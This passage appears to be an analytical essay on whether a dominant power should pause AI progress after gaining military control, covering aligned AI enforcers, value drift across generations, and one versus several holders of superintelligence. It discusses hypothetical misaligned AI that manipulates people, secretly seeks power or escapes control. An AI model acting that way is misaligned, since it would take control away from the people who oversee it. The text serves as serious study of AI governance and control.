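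| Designing successors | The training of the next system | Hardly at all, once people no longer understand the work | Give the successor its own aims |

In theory, an AI could design weapons without ever acting outside a laboratory. The 2026 essay that predicted a single military power argues that confining it this way probably wouldn't make it much safer. An AI able to design weapons that could defeat a great power would probably also understand its own situation very well and be able to act without help. After the victory, the leader would need that AI, or a similar one, to watch every country for secret AI projects.

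A peaceful coalition might have to trust its AI even more. If one member could leave the agreement and disable the monitoring on its territory, the others would still have reason to arm. According to the essay, a stable agreement would therefore probably need AI enforcers too strong for any of the great powers to defeat. If those enforcers turned out to be badly aligned, people could not defeat them either.

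Designing successors is harder because errors can add up. If each generation of AI has a 95% chance of passing on the intended aims to the next, the chance that those aims survive ten generations is only about 60%. Later systems might also think in concepts that people can't follow, and become so persuasive that nobody could tell impartial advice from manipulation.

### The argument for stopping after dominance

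The essay argues from this difference that whoever gains military dominance should then stop making AI smarter, perhaps for several generations. The argument has five premises.

1. One state or coalition will probably gain lasting military control of the world.
2. Once it has, no rival can force it to keep improving its AI.
3. AI at about the level of the best human experts is enough to gain and keep this control.
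4. Keeping the peace requires much less alignment than designing ever more capable successors.
5. A superintelligence would not make the control much gentler.

The first premise has the same weakness as Russell's forecast, because an unstable rivalry can last for decades. But the rest of the argument requires only that dominance be possible, since the advice doesn't apply if nobody dominates.

The second premise is the strongest. The usual reason for continuing to advance AI is that someone worse will otherwise do it first. A power that can stop everyone else no longer has that reason, but it may still have others. According to the essay, the people who built the winning AI would probably be rich, admired and used to seeing its abilities rise, and AI advisers might repeat their builders' enthusiasm. Companies within the dominant country could also keep racing one another unless their government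 stopped them.

The third premise probably holds if the nuclear powers cooperate. If a great power only months behind resisted, human-level AI would struggle to build and deploy weapons in time, so the leader might need a superintelligence to win. The leader would then have to stop AI development at that more dangerous level, or hand enforcement back to a weaker system and shut down the stronger one.

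The essay supports its fourth premise with a thought experiment in which a human mind can be copied into a computer. The author knows people he would trust, if copied a billion times, to keep the peace and stop others from building superintelligence without interfering in anything else. Building an aligned superintelligence seems much harder to him, but he thinks a few years of work might produce human-level AI that deserves similar trust. That trust is easier to accept for copied humans than for AI, because people have long experience of judging each other's character.

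The fifth premise is harder to assess. A superintelligence might find ways to disarm states with fewer deaths, or to monitor them without reading private messages. The author accepts that it could do somewhat better than human-level AI, but either way an AI would be enforcing rules on every country. If human-level AI could disarm a resisting state only through a war that killed millions, the superintelligence's advantage would be much larger than he suggests.

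### Objections to a long pause

A long pause could turn into permanent stagnation. The dominant power might care more about staying in charge than about improving the world. One commenter would rather trust a thoughtful AI than the current leaders of states or AI companies. The essay's answer is to fix dates in advance. For example, AI could advance again after 100 years, and the first ship could leave to settle other stars after 200, unless 80% of people voted against it. A ruler who controls the only army can ignore such a timetable, so its value depends on whether the AI enforcers would obey it or the ruler.

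The author thinks that if later generations never feel ready for superintelligence, perhaps they should not build it. He expects that human-level AI and systems that are superhuman only at narrow tasks, such as designing spacecraft, could bring most of the benefits. He thinks the risk from natural disasters and other outside dangers during a pause is very small, especially if people soon settle places such as Mars.

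Another worry is that the enforcers could slowly drift from their purpose. He replied that it would be very surprising if a group of AI systems wise enough to guide an intelligence explosion safely were not wise enough to notice its own drift. This answers people who would let the same systems guide the explosion. But the enforcers would have a century to drift, while an explosion might last a few years.

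Let *m* be the chance that the enforcers stay faithful for the whole pause, *s* the chance that building superintelligence goes well if the leader continues now, and *s*′ the same chance after the pause. If people will build superintelligence eventually, the pause is better when

*m* × *s*′ > *s*.

The table shows how high *s*′ would have to be after a pause of 100 years.

| Yearly risk of drift | Chance of no drift in 100 years | *s*′ needed if *s* is 60% | *s*′ needed if *s* is 20% |
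|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 66% | 22% |
| 0.5% | 61% | 99% | 33% |
| 1% | 37% | Impossible | 55% |

Someone who thinks continuing now would probably end in disaster should accept a pause even if its enforcers are fairly unreliable, while someone more hopeful about continuing would need very reliable ones. A shorter pause would also reduce the risk that the enforcers drift. If that risk is 1% a year, they have a 74% chance of staying faithful for 30 years, about one generation.

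Some critics doubt that AI could be trustworthy enough to handle enforcement but not the rest. One commenter argued that by the time people hand enforcement to AI, they have either aligned it well enough to manage everything else or already doomed themselves. The author replied by imagining AI systems about as thoughtful and kind as the average researcher at an AI company. He thinks a large group of such systems, with checks and balances among them, could keep the peace and stay loyal to democracy. He would be much more afraid to let them decide whether it was safe to build something smarter and then align it.

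His reply is convincing about competence. An honest AI may be able to block rivals but be poor at designing a successor, and a mistake in enforcement is often easier to correct than a mistake in a successor's aims. His reply is less convincing about loyalty, because an AI that secretly wants power is as dangerous with a monopoly on force as it is when training new AI.

More time may also fail to solve the remaining problems. Another commenter noted that Plan A already includes at least five years of study at the level of the best human experts, and doubted that a longer pause would teach people how to align something incomprehensibly smarter than themselves. The author answered that five to ten years, about two election cycles, is too short for most people to understand and consent to the change. He would prefer to let several generations grow up, become wiser, and perhaps later use genetic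 engineering or merge with machines. That would give people more say in the decision, but it relies more on hope about future generations than on a method of alignment.

The simplest objection is that a pause today would be safer than one after somebody has conquered the world. The author agrees and offers his proposal as a fallback in case countries fail to pause earlier, but a government that plans for the fallback may put less effort into an early pause.

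### One holder or several

A single holder of superintelligence can enforce a pause and has nobody to race against, but several holders can restrain one another. If one becomes a dictatorship or loses control of its AI, the others may still be able to resist. *All Watched Over* makes this case for spreading power from the start, and compares concentrating AI for a good purpose to bloody revolutions, which often end in authoritarian rule.

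Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's case for several holders assumes a large population of systems, but only a few developers are near the frontier. If each of five systems has an independent 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 41%. But a single aligned system may not be able to protect people from the other four.

The argument against having several holders is that the arrangement would not last. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a world where AI follows orders and many people have it. In that world, whoever attacks first would probably win, by hiding and improving their AI, so even holders who want peace have reason to strike first. A commenter on AI researcher Richard Ngo's post *Distributed vs centralized agents* also expects that the first AI able to stop the others from progressing will do so.

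Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show how strong this argument can be with an example in which the second system lags by months while attacks and defences take only days. The chance of a single survivor is then at least 92%. But if disarming a great power takes years of building and launching equipment, a rival six months behind has time to prepare a defence. Several holders are therefore less likely to survive if the contest depends on software than if it depends on factories.

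Ngo has suggested that a single centre of power may seem natural partly because centralised solutions are easier to imagine. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* also observes that most plausible scenarios for the near future lean towards one centre, whether a government project or an escaped AI. Scenarios with one decision-maker are easier to write, which is a reason to examine these forecasts more closely but does not show that they are wrong.

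The historical evidence is mixed. The Holy Roman Empire contained about 300 sovereign states in 1648, and one participant in the debate counts about seven in the same territory today. Yet the United Nations has grown from 51 members in 1945 to 193, mostly because empires broke up. Long-lived balances between states or species are also a biased sample, because the unstable ones have disappeared.

One online forecast assumes that the leading project is twice as likely to seek sole dominance as a balance of power. It puts the chance of avoiding catastrophe at 25% if the project seeks dominance and 75% if it seeks a balance. The overall chance is then about 42%, compared with 75% if every leader sought a balance. These numbers are guesses, but they show how the leader's more likely aim could also be the more dangerous one.

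The best number of holders within one country may differ from the best number in the world. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* concludes that merging Western projects would probably reduce racing among them and might make their secrets easier to protect, but that the effect on the race with China is unclear. A merger would also remove the independent suppliers that a government needs as a check on insiders. If security is the main reason for merging, strict rules for several companies might provide much of that security while keeping the suppliers independent.

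Ngo's post offers a way to think about a compromise. He writes that centralised agents are more efficient, while distributed ones are more robust, meaning they perform well even in situations nobody predicted. An organisation that relies on one leader is vulnerable if someone deceives or captures that leader. He hopes to understand how an agent could be both efficient and robust, though he says much of the theory is still missing.

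A coalition could apply this to enforcement by having three separately built AI systems vote before anyone uses force. Suppose each has a 10% chance of being compromised. If all three must agree, the chance that compromised systems can order an attack is 0.1%, but the chance that they can block a justified action is 27%. If two votes are enough, both risks are about 3%. These figures assume that the systems fail independently, so their developers would have to train them by different methods and keep any one government from controlling two of them.
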